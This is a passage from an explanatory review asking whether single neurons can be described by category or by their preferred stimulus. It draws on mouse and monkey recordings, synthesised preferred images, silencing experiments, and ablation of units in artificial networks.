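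The mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus from the left or right of a screen to the centre, and earned water for turning it the correct way. Within each block of trials, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time. Posani and colleagues used a regression model to predict each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. For each neuron, they added up each variable's coefficients over the trial to get the neuron's sensitivity to that variable. They kept only neurons that the model predicted well enough and regions with at least 50 such neurons, which left 20 regions for the clustering test.

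Only three of the 20 regions passed after correction for multiple tests: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the forelimb part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex did not pass, so even primary sensory regions were not reliably categorical.

The groups also reflected more than sensory detection. In the primary visual area, they depended mainly on the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice. In the auditory area, they depended on reward and whisker movement, and in the forelimb area, on the wheel and the choice. Labelling these neurons by area would miss most of what distinguishes the groups.

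The primary visual area also shows why the Gaussian comparison is needed. A sorted plot of its neurons showed five clusters, but three of them were still visible in a sample of artificial neurons. The area passed the test only because its silhouette score was higher than that of the artificial data. The dorsal anterior cingulate, a prefrontal area, seemed to contain clusters too, including one driven by whisker movement, but it scored no better than the artificial populations.

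Posani and colleagues next compared the regions by their position in a hierarchy that runs from sensory to cognitive areas, based on anatomical connections. For the measures that depend on conditions, they used the 16 combinations of four binary variables: whisker movement, block, contrast and side.

| Measure | Rank correlation with position in the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Clustering of the eight sensitivities (*z*) | −0.63 |
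| The same, including how the sensitivities changed over time | −0.67 |
| Clustering of average responses in 16 conditions (*z*) | −0.62 |
| Participation ratio | 0.75 |
| Number of conditions that a linear readout could tell apart | 0.74 |

Clustering therefore fell towards the cognitive areas, while dimensionality rose. A mathematical argument links the two. Since copies of a neuron add no dimensions, a population made up of *k* groups of identical neurons has at most *k*. Real groups are looser. For randomly placed groups and *M* conditions, Posani and colleagues derive a maximum participation ratio of

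PR(max) = *M k*(1 + σ²)² / [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + σ²)²]

Here σ is the spread of the neurons within a group, relative to the spread of the group centres. With four groups and 16 conditions, the maximum dimensionality is 3.0 if the groups are perfectly tight. If σ is 1, it rises to 7.8, the same as for 16 perfectly tight groups. Categorical populations can therefore have many dimensions if the neurons within each group differ enough, and a shared label leaves out those differences.

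The formula predicted the measured participation ratios fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 across regions. But the number of distinguishable conditions also rose along the hierarchy, from as few as five in one region to all 16 in another, so weaker clustering alone does not explain the rise in dimensionality.

Shattering dimensionality, by contrast, was above 90% of its maximum in almost every region, including the categorical ones. Posani and colleagues defined it as the share of random splits that a linear readout could classify with at least 65% accuracy. That threshold is low, and they first merged any conditions the readout could not tell apart, so a region that distinguished only five conditions could score close to the maximum even though much of the information about the original 16 was missing. Posani's abstract for a talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations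 along the cortical hierarchy* (CNRS, 2026), similarly limits the claim to information that each area encodes.

Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, says of specialised neurons in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*: "they are the exceptions. They're not the rule." The evidence supports this for one simple task in highly trained mice. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that several complex tasks might reveal more groups. Their regression model also explained only 16% of the variance in the neurons' activity on average, so how similar two neurons are in the eight sensitivities may not match how similar they are in the rest of their activity.

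### Groups that span regions

Groups reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions. They left out the three regions that were already significantly clustered on their own and combined the others into larger anatomical modules. The somatomotor module had a *z* of about 7 and the medial module about 5, but the prefrontal and lateral modules were no more clustered than the artificial populations. Cortical neurons from all the included regions were also significantly clustered when pooled together. Pooling can produce clusters even if each region is a single cloud, because the clouds can lie in different places. For example, neurons in one region may tend to be more sensitive to movement than neurons in another.

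Posani and colleagues take this as evidence that their test can detect groups where they exist. But pooling also adds neurons, which makes the test more powerful, so this is only partial reassurance that the test would detect groups in single regions. The prefrontal module did not pass even after pooling, which is more persuasive evidence that its neurons lack strong groups, at least in this task.

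In a later study, *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders*, Salimian, Grier and Kaufman (2026) imaged 39,398 neurons in five motor and somatosensory areas while six mice reached for water at 15 locations. They described each neuron by features of its response, such as how sharply it was tuned, how long the response lasted and how linearly the response depended on the target's location. The neurons formed four subpopulations, each spread across several areas and spatially intermingled with the others.

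This contradicts the survey less directly than it might seem, because Posani and colleagues grouped neurons by the variables their responses depended on, whereas Salimian and colleagues grouped them largely by the form of that dependence. Two neurons that respond briefly and are sharply tuned could belong to the same subpopulation even if they prefer different targets, so the subpopulation's label could be accurate without identifying either neuron's preferred target.

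### The opposite trend in monkeys

The rise in dimensionality towards the cognitive areas of the mouse cortex conflicts with an earlier result from monkeys. *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex* (von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues, 2018) compared visual, temporal, parietal and frontal areas while monkeys categorised stimuli by shape, colour or direction of motion. Visual areas mostly represented the stimuli, while the prefrontal cortex mostly represented the task and the categories. Dimensionality fell progressively from the sensory areas to the frontal ones. Barrett and Miller (2026) similarly argue that the cortex in general compresses sensory signals into fewer, more stable and more relevant dimensions, discarding detail.

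Differences between the species and the choice of conditions may each explain part of the conflict. When many stimuli belong to one category, an area that distinguishes the stimuli needs more dimensions than an area that represents only the category. In the mouse study's dimensionality analysis, the stimulus varied only between two sides and two levels of contrast, so visual areas had few differences to represent. Cognitive areas may combine the other two variables, the block and whisker movement, with the stimulus more than sensory areas do. When Stringer and colleagues showed mice thousands of natural images, they found many dimensions in the visual cortex. Higher areas may therefore lose dimensions that describe the stimulus and gain dimensions that describe combinations of task variables. An experiment with many stimuli and several task variables could test this explanation.

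### A group whose content changes

Even a real group of neurons may not always encode the same information. In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in August 2026, Yuma Osako and colleagues trained mice to report whether two tones were the same. The mice had to remember the first tone until they heard the second, then hold a plan of action until they could respond. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and looked for groups that encoded each kind of information.

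According to Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, the parietal neurons appeared to store only the tone. In the prefrontal cortex, one group stored the first tone during the first delay and the planned action during the second. Osako and colleagues might have called these cells tone-memory neurons if they had recorded only the first delay, or action-planning neurons if they had recorded only the second. They instead describe the group by its computation, which is holding information in working memory. That description covers both delays, but to decode the neurons' activity at a given moment, an observer must also know which stage of the task the mouse has reached.

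### When groups should form

Theories of modularity try to explain why neurons specialise in some circumstances and mix variables in others. One explanation is that neurons adopt whichever arrangement uses the least energy. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that signals both increases and decreases needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its lowest response from falling below zero. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell et al., 2025) shows that the most energy-efficient arrangement therefore depends on which combinations of the variables' values occur.

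Suppose two variables, *a* and *b*, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero and a variance of *V*, and that a neuron's energy cost is its average squared rate. Two specialised neurons can fire at rates of *a* + 1 and *b* + 1, at a cost of *V* + 1 each. Two mixed neurons can carry the same information with the rates

(*a* + *b*)/√2 + *c* and (*a* − *b*)/√2 + *c*

where *c* is the baseline. If *a* and *b* can take extreme values at the same time, *a* + *b* can fall to −2, so *c* must be √2 and the average cost per neuron is *V* + 2. Specialised neurons are then cheaper. But if one variable is always near zero when the other is extreme, so that |*a*| + |*b*| never exceeds 1, a baseline of 1/√2 is enough. The average cost falls to *V* + 0.5, and mixing is cheaper.

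In this theory, the same two variables can lead to specialised neurons in one environment and mixed neurons in another. Mixing can also arise just because it saves energy, without the nonlinear combinations that Rigotti and colleagues emphasised. But Posani and colleagues doubt that these savings matter much, because the brain's baseline energy consumption is so high.

Groups can also form for computational reasons. Posani and colleagues cite work by Dubreuil and colleagues on recurrent artificial networks, in which only complex tasks required groups. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (2024), Johnston and Fusi found that modules can emerge even without a penalty for energy or connections. Such modules can help a network generalise and learn new tasks more quickly in a familiar context.

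Some of these modules would be hard to find by clustering neurons. In what Johnston and Fusi call explicit modularity, different neurons are active in different contexts, so the neurons form groups. In implicit modularity, activity in different contexts varies along perpendicular directions, but the same neurons can be active in more than one context. For example, two neurons might rise and fall together in one context and change in opposite directions in the other. A linear readout can keep the contexts apart by using the sum of the two rates for the first and the difference for the second. But because both neurons are active in both contexts, a search for a separate group of neurons for each context would not find one.

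## When does describing a neuron by its preferred stimulus work?

Even if neurons do not fall into groups, each one could still have an accurate description of its own. The visual cortex is a good place to test this because experimenters can vary images at will, and because the primary visual area (V1) was one of the few regions where Posani and colleagues found distinct groups.

For one kind of neuron, the preferred stimulus is almost a complete description. Suppose a neuron multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds the results, and its firing rate rises with the total:

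*r* = *g*(**w** · **x**)

Here **x** is the list of pixel values, **w** is the list of weights, and *g* is an increasing function. Among images of equal contrast, the one with the largest weighted sum has the same pattern as the weights. An experimenter who finds this image can rank the neuron's responses to other images by how much each image overlaps with it, and needs to measure only *g* to predict the size of those responses.

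Many neurons in V1 are not like this. Complex cells respond to a striped pattern of the right orientation wherever its stripes fall in the receptive field. The standard model squares and adds the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

*r* = (**w**₁ · **x**)² + (**w**₂ · **x**)²

An image that matches **w**₁ drives this cell as strongly as possible, and so does one that matches **w**₂. But the overlap between the two images is zero, so an experimenter who found one and used it as a template would predict no response to the other.

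### Synthesising a preferred image

Hubel and Wiesel could find the best stimulus only among those they tried. A digital twin, an artificial network trained to predict a particular neuron's response to any image, allows a much wider search. Researchers record the neuron's responses to many natural images and fit the network to them. They then start from random noise and change the pixels step by step:

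**x** ← **x** + *η*∇*f*(**x**)

where *f*(**x**) is the predicted response, the gradient ∇*f*(**x**) shows how much each pixel would raise it, and *η* is a small step size. When the predicted response stops rising, they show the resulting image to the animal.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this in mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019). They showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice, trained the network overnight, and presented the synthesised images on the following days. For each mouse they chose 150 neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well. They matched the contrast of the synthesised images and compared them with several alternatives. One was the neuron's linear receptive field, the best **w** for a model like the first equation. Another was the best Gabor patch, a small striped pattern that fades at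 the edges and is the textbook preferred stimulus for V1.

| Synthesised image compared with | Neurons | Stronger response to synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

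The synthesised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so the textbook description was wrong for many of these neurons, even though V1 is among the best-understood parts of the brain. The synthesised images had a less consistent advantage over cropped natural images, and the best crops often closely resembled the synthesised image.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and colleagues published a similar experiment the same year on V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques. According to MIT News, the group's models had first learned to recognise objects in more than a million labelled images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a 2024 study that reuses the recordings, describes 640 greyscale pictures of objects on unrelated natural backgrounds. The researchers used responses to such pictures to fit a model of each recording site, then synthesised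 "stretch" images meant to produce as much activity as possible at one site. These raised firing rates above the levels that natural images had produced. The natural images were a limited sample, though, so an untested one may drive a site more strongly than any in the sample did.

These experiments are strong evidence that the models predict which images excite a neuron. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, describes such experiments as a move from correlational to causal evidence. They show that the image causes the neuron to fire, but not whether the firing affects what the animal sees, which is the question Parker and Newsome's criteria address.

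The mouse experiment also shows that a neuron's peak response may reveal little about its ordinary responses. Each synthesised image excited its neuron more than the linear receptive field did, but when Walker and colleagues used the image as a linear filter, it predicted the neuron's responses less well. The model estimated that only 1.6% of natural images produced at least half the response to the synthesised image, and only 0.04% produced at least three quarters, so a neuron's responses to natural images are nearly always far below its peak.

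The search also does not show whether quite different images would work equally well. Walker and colleagues reached similar images from different random starting points and concluded that the neurons they studied had few obvious invariances, which are changes to an image that leave the response the same. But *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) searched specifically for varied images that strongly excite the same V1 neuron, and found them. A single preferred image therefore cannot show which of its details could change without affecting the response.

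### Descriptions in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for describing neurons one at a time in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They asked whether a written description of a neuron contains enough information to produce new images that excite or suppress it. They ran 1.2 million photographs through digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and, if the neuron had enough baseline activity to be suppressed, the 15 with the lowest.

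A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. For each neuron, it then used the captions to summarise what the images at each extreme had in common. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. An image generator produced new pictures from the descriptions, and the researchers shifted, rotated and scaled each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. They adjusted random photographs in the same way for comparison.

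The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the best picture passed each threshold. Percentiles refer to each neuron's predicted responses to natural images.

| Area and threshold | Neurons | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
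| V1, above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is large, so the descriptions clearly carry information about what drives each neuron. Lad and colleagues conclude that individually interpretable neurons are more common than researchers have traditionally thought. The method also rediscovered orientation tuning in V1 without being told to look for it. It did worst on suppression in V1, perhaps because precise orientations and stripe widths are hard to put into words or hard for an image generator to draw.

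However, Lad and colleagues tested the new pictures only on the digital twins, not on monkeys. They also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded 48% of the recorded V4 neurons. If the excluded neurons are harder to predict because their selectivity is more complicated, the success rate for V4 as a whole would be lower. The photographs used to find the extremes came from ImageNet, a large image collection also used to train the network inside the V4 twin, and the captioning and image-generating models probably learned from similar material. All these systems may therefore handle features common in such photographs easily. The random photographs had the same advantage and still did badly, but this comparison does not test whether the descriptions would work for very different images.

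A picture can also pass the threshold with a much weaker response than those that defined the neuron's preference. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th percentile, while the description comes from the top 15.

A description that is too narrow could also pass the test. Suppose a neuron responds to any curved orange edge, and its description mentions a parrot's beak. Pictures of parrots would excite the neuron, so the description would pass, even though oranges and traffic cones might work equally well. In the eye-like example, the generated pictures did not fully show that the neuron responded whatever the background colour.

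Above all, the test concerns only the extremes of the response, so the same description would pass for both of the imaginary units C and D in the tone task. To check whether a description also fits ordinary responses, one would have to use it to predict the neuron's activity for images chosen without regard to how strongly the neuron responds to them.

Lad and colleagues compared how similar each pair of neurons was in activity with how similar the pair's written descriptions were. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the population's organisation, but this comparison again used each neuron's most activating images.

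### Neurons with two important features

In a related study of the same areas, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found that many neurons have a preferred feature that raises their firing above baseline and a different feature that lowers it. This suppression is visible only in neurons that fire at a reasonable rate without stimulation. The researchers called neurons "sparse" if they responded strongly to a few ordinary images and hardly at all to the rest, and "non-sparse" if their responses were more evenly distributed, with no sharp boundary between the two groups. Of the 205 well-predicted V4 neurons, 168 were non-sparse.

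A neuron's least activating images resembled one another about as much as its most activating images did. They were not simply opposites of the preferred feature, such as a horizontal edge for a neuron that prefers vertical ones. Unlike the test of written descriptions, this study checked some of the predictions against recorded activity. Non-sparse neurons had tended to fire below baseline for the image that the study's twins predicted would produce the weakest response, out of a set the monkeys had seen.

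Karantzas and colleagues then tried to predict responses to about 200,000 computer-generated images of textured objects from only two numbers per image:

*r* ≈ *b* + *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂

Here *s*₁ is the image's similarity to the neuron's most activating image, *s*₂ is its similarity to the least activating one, and the other terms are fitted constants. In non-sparse V4 neurons, the formula explained 23% of the variance in the twins' predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing either reference image alone also made the predictions significantly worse. In sparse neurons, it explained 13%, and only the most activating image mattered.

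The two extremes carry information about ordinary responses but leave most of the variation unexplained. Noise cannot be the reason, because the twin gives the same prediction every time. The similarity measure may be partly responsible, because it came from human judgements and may miss details that affect a monkey's neurons. A better measure might explain more of the variation.

A stimulus that excites one neuron often suppresses another, and images chosen for one monkey's neurons also strongly excited or suppressed neurons in another monkey. Three visual areas of the mouse showed a similar pattern. In a non-sparse neuron, a low firing rate can be evidence that a particular feature is present, whereas in Barlow's theory only high rates count as such evidence.

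### Face cells and axes

In parts of the monkey's temporal cortex, many neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Calling them face cells is useful but does not explain how they distinguish one face from another. Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed an answer in 2017. As Karantzas and colleagues summarise it, faces vary along about 50 dimensions, and each cell's response is roughly a linear function of a face's position along one axis through this space.

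With only two dimensions, a cell might have the response

*r* = 20 + 3*x* + 4*y*

where *x* and *y* describe how a face differs from the average. Faces at (4, 0) and (0, 3) look different but both produce a response of 32. Moving from one to the other is a change at right angles to the cell's axis, which the cell ignores. In a space of 50 dimensions, there are 49 independent directions like this.

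Such a cell has no preferred person. Its response keeps rising as the face moves further along the axis, at least until the firing rate reaches its limit, so the best face in an experiment is whichever one lies furthest along. Yet this is also where a preferred stimulus can be most informative. If the experimenter compares faces at an equal distance from the average, the best one points exactly along the axis and predicts the responses to all the others, just as the best image does for a linear neuron. The best face therefore indicates the direction the cell responds to rather than the identity of a person.

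The axis may not be specific to faces either. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Kasper Vinken and colleagues examined how neurons in and around the face-selective areas of macaques responded to hundreds of non-face objects. These responses were weaker but still varied between objects, and they predicted how strongly a neuron preferred faces. Vinken and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should describe a face cell by its direction in a general space of objects, and they criticise the habit of studying such cells only with their most effective stimuli.

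Brain scans suggest that human category-selective areas also represent more than their preferred category. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, analysed scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 natural images. They broke down the activity of areas selective for faces, bodies or scenes into components that could only add to one another, and kept the 8 to 20 in each area that recurred in all four people. Most components related to the area's preferred category, but some did not, and even the most selective points in the scans reflected several components.

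Since scans pool many neurons, the result is compatible with narrowly tuned single cells. The components' names also came largely from top examples. Volunteers suggested labels after viewing the 20 highest-scoring images for each component, although van Dyck and colleagues then used all the training images to choose the best-fitting labels.

### When the search determines the answer

A synthesised preferred image also depends on the kinds of images the generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for each recording site in the visual cortex of two macaques. One search used a generator that tends to produce textures, and the other used one that produces realistic objects. They scored each image by the site's own firing rate, so they did not need a digital twin, and an evolutionary algorithm used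 the scores to create the next set. They counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its initial level.

| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage that contributes to object recognition, the two searches reached similar firing rates with very different pictures. For one site, one search produced a brown curved surface and the other a bird-like creature on grass. A researcher who used only the object generator might have called this a bird site. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

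Wang and Ponce think the sites responded to local features that both pictures shared, such as the curve of the bird's neck. The alternative is that one site responds to several unrelated things. Their evidence favours shared features, but the effect is small. On a measure of image similarity, pairs of pictures from the same site scored 0.414 on average, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The difference is statistically significant, but some sites could still have more than one kind of preferred image.

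In the inferotemporal cortex, the preferred kind of image also depended on when the researchers counted the spikes. Textures produced the stronger response from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and objects did so from about 110 milliseconds. Averaged over the whole response, the two were about equal.

The experiments may help reconcile the face cells' steadily rising responses with the peaked tuning curves found elsewhere. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, had proposed that a classic tuning curve is a slice through a many-dimensional landscape. Suppose one slice is a bell curve with a peak of 100 spikes per second and a width of 1. At distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 from the peak, the neuron fires at 88, 61, 32 and 14 spikes per second. An experimenter who sampled only this range would see an almost straight slope and might conclude that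 the neuron measures position along an axis.

Wang and Ponce (2026) varied images along many directions from the endpoint of an object search. Where the search had raised firing substantially, 52% of the significant tuning curves were bell-shaped and 12% rose or fell steadily. Where it had not, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. These results fit the idea that a slope is often one side of a distant peak, but they do not prove that face cells have such a peak, since a firing rate can level off without ever falling.

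### Concept cells

The best-known candidates for a one-word description are the concept cells that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 in the medial temporal lobe of people with epilepsy. One neuron responded to varied pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to the other people and things the researchers showed. The pictures differed so much that a shared visual detail is unlikely to explain the responses, so her name describes the results better than any list of shapes or colours.

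No patient can view pictures of everything they know. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 people and things, a neuron responds to 50 of them, and a session tests 100 of the 10,000 at random. The neuron has about a 39% chance of responding to at least one. If it does respond, there is a 77% chance that it responds to exactly one, and it would look like a cell for a single concept even though it also responds to 49 others. Such a session can therefore show that a neuron is highly selective, but not that it represents only one thing.

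Conversely, Lad and colleagues point out that a neuron may seem to have no clear preference only because the experiment did not include the images that excite it most. Testing more images would then make the neuron easier to describe.

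## Does a unit's selectivity predict what happens when it is removed?

A neuron can have a clear preferred stimulus and still have no effect on the animal's behavior, so one of Parker and Newsome's criteria is that removing a set of neurons should impair perception. Researchers call this ablation, whether they destroy the units or only silence them. In animals, they often use a drug to silence a whole patch of cortex for a few hours, while in an artificial network they can switch off a single unit by fixing its activity at zero.

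### Silencing two areas of the monkey cortex

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced area MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which are both active while a monkey judges motion. MT neurons are tuned to the direction of motion, and many LIP neurons fire when the monkey plans to look at a particular place. As the monkey watches, an LIP neuron's firing gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. This resembles a running total of the evidence for one answer. In an influential model, LIP either computes this total from MT's signals or reflects it.

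Two monkeys watched a patch of drifting stripes for about a second, then reported its net direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers first recorded from both areas and calculated each neuron's choice probability. Given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, this is the probability that an observer who sees only the neuron's firing can tell which choice was made on which trial. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

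They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used nearby electrodes to confirm that the firing had stopped. The part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover contained the motion in the MT sessions and one of the two targets in the LIP sessions.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |
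| Accuracy with the drug, for motion the monkey would otherwise judge correctly 90% of the time | 67% | 89% |

The last row is an illustration. It uses the type of curve that Katz and colleagues fitted to the monkeys' choices and assumes no bias towards either target:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βx*))

Here *P* is the probability of choosing a given target, *x* is the strength of the motion towards it, and *β* is the monkey's sensitivity.

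Removing the neurons that predicted the choices better therefore had less effect. Timing may partly explain this. Katz and colleagues counted LIP spikes over a 400-millisecond window that ended 100 milliseconds before the eye movement. The window usually fell after the motion had stopped, when the monkey had probably already decided, so a neuron that only helped to prepare the eye movement would also have predicted the choice.

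The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets. Silencing LIP reduced their choices of the target on the affected side by about 9% and made their eye movements to that side less accurate. Using only one of the two tasks would have been misleading about what LIP does.

### When other neurons take over

Other neurons might have compensated for the loss of LIP in the motion task. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this but found no noticeable change in performance within or across sessions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) found both kinds of change. In four monkeys, the team silenced a region of LIP about 1.5 times as large as the one Katz and colleagues had silenced. Two of the monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets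 had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, every monkey chose the target on the affected side less often than before the injection. In most sessions this bias had nearly disappeared after 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

The median session in the 2016 study lasted 409 trials, so averaging over a whole session could have hidden much of a temporary bias. That cannot be the full explanation, because Katz and colleagues also checked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections missed many of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and the compensation faster.

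Their result is good evidence that LIP can influence a decision, but weaker support for the idea that LIP adds up the evidence, because the main effect was a bias against one side, and changes in sensitivity differed between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere, which represents the evidence for both answers, could have preserved the monkeys' sensitivity. But a monkey that neglected one side of space would show a similar bias. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, the monkeys still strongly favoured the unaffected side, so the compensation was specific to the trained task.

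Even silencing MT neurons can have only a temporary effect. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions while monkeys watched moving dots. Strong suppression made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction less often, as if about 2% fewer of the dots had been moving that way. The effect faded over each session and was largely absent when the motion lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Katz and colleagues silenced a far larger part of MT, which perhaps left too few similar neurons to compensate.

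LIP's contribution also depends on the task. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that its role in free choices is mostly limited to those made with the eyes. But *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* (2025) describes experiments in which monkeys sorted motion into learned categories and answered with their hands. Inactivating LIP in those experiments indicated that it helps evaluate the stimulus itself.

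Researchers have also begun to use silencing to separate the different jobs involved in a decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports the effects of silencing part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. According to a model fitted to the monkeys' choices and response times, this raised the amount of evidence they needed to choose one of the targets by 31.9%. The colliculus may therefore help to end a decision once there is enough evidence. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) examines where choice-related signals come from. It compares how well slow electrical signals in MT and V4 predicted monkeys' choices before and after the neurons there were silenced. If a signal still predicts choices after the silencing, that prediction cannot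 depend on those neurons' spikes.

### Removing one unit at a time

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, remove any of them, and test the damaged network on thousands of images. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should use such networks to check whether their methods lead to correct conclusions. In her view, such work has already shown that the tuning of single cells matters far less than the neuroscience literature suggests.

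Part of her evidence comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each unit in three image classifiers preferred one class of images, such as ships or frogs:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*₂ is its average activity for all other classes. The result is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes.

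Morcos and colleagues then fixed each unit's activity at zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units again did no more damage than removing others. The researchers concluded that studying networks by focusing on highly selective units, or on the inputs that excite a unit most, could be misleading.

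A unit can score low on Morcos and colleagues' measure of selectivity and still be informative. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit with an activity of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit with an activity of 10 for five classes and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of only 0.38 but carries 1 bit. They therefore repeated the analysis using the information each unit carries about the class, but this was also a poor predictor of the damage from removing a unit.

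Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't reveal the damage to individual classes. In one of their networks, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, the images that activated one unit most showed beds. Removing this unit lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points.

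Averaging accuracy across classes can even reverse the ranking of units by importance. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes. Removing a specialised unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Removing a general unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point, so overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit in their network was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

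Some of this could be luck, because one class out of 365 will always do worst. Suppose removing a unit turned a random 5% of images from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but with 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 7 points. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions in the layer's activity, each a weighted combination of all the units. This did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing single units. The damaged classes also matched the units' top-activating examples. For instance, removing a unit whose examples showed waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

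A unit's preferred class is still an unreliable guide to the damage caused by removing it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, given the unit's selectivity for every class. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, far better than guessing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular ones, and some not at all.

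### How a removal can mislead

Removing a unit may have no effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each have an activity of 1 when a picture contains a wheel and 0 when it does not. A readout adds their activities and outputs "wheel" if the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, but removing both prevents the readout from detecting wheels. Raising one unit's activity to 1 when there is no wheel would make the readout output "wheel", so this intervention can reveal an influence that removal misses. Researchers also use it to steer language models with sparse-autoencoder latents.

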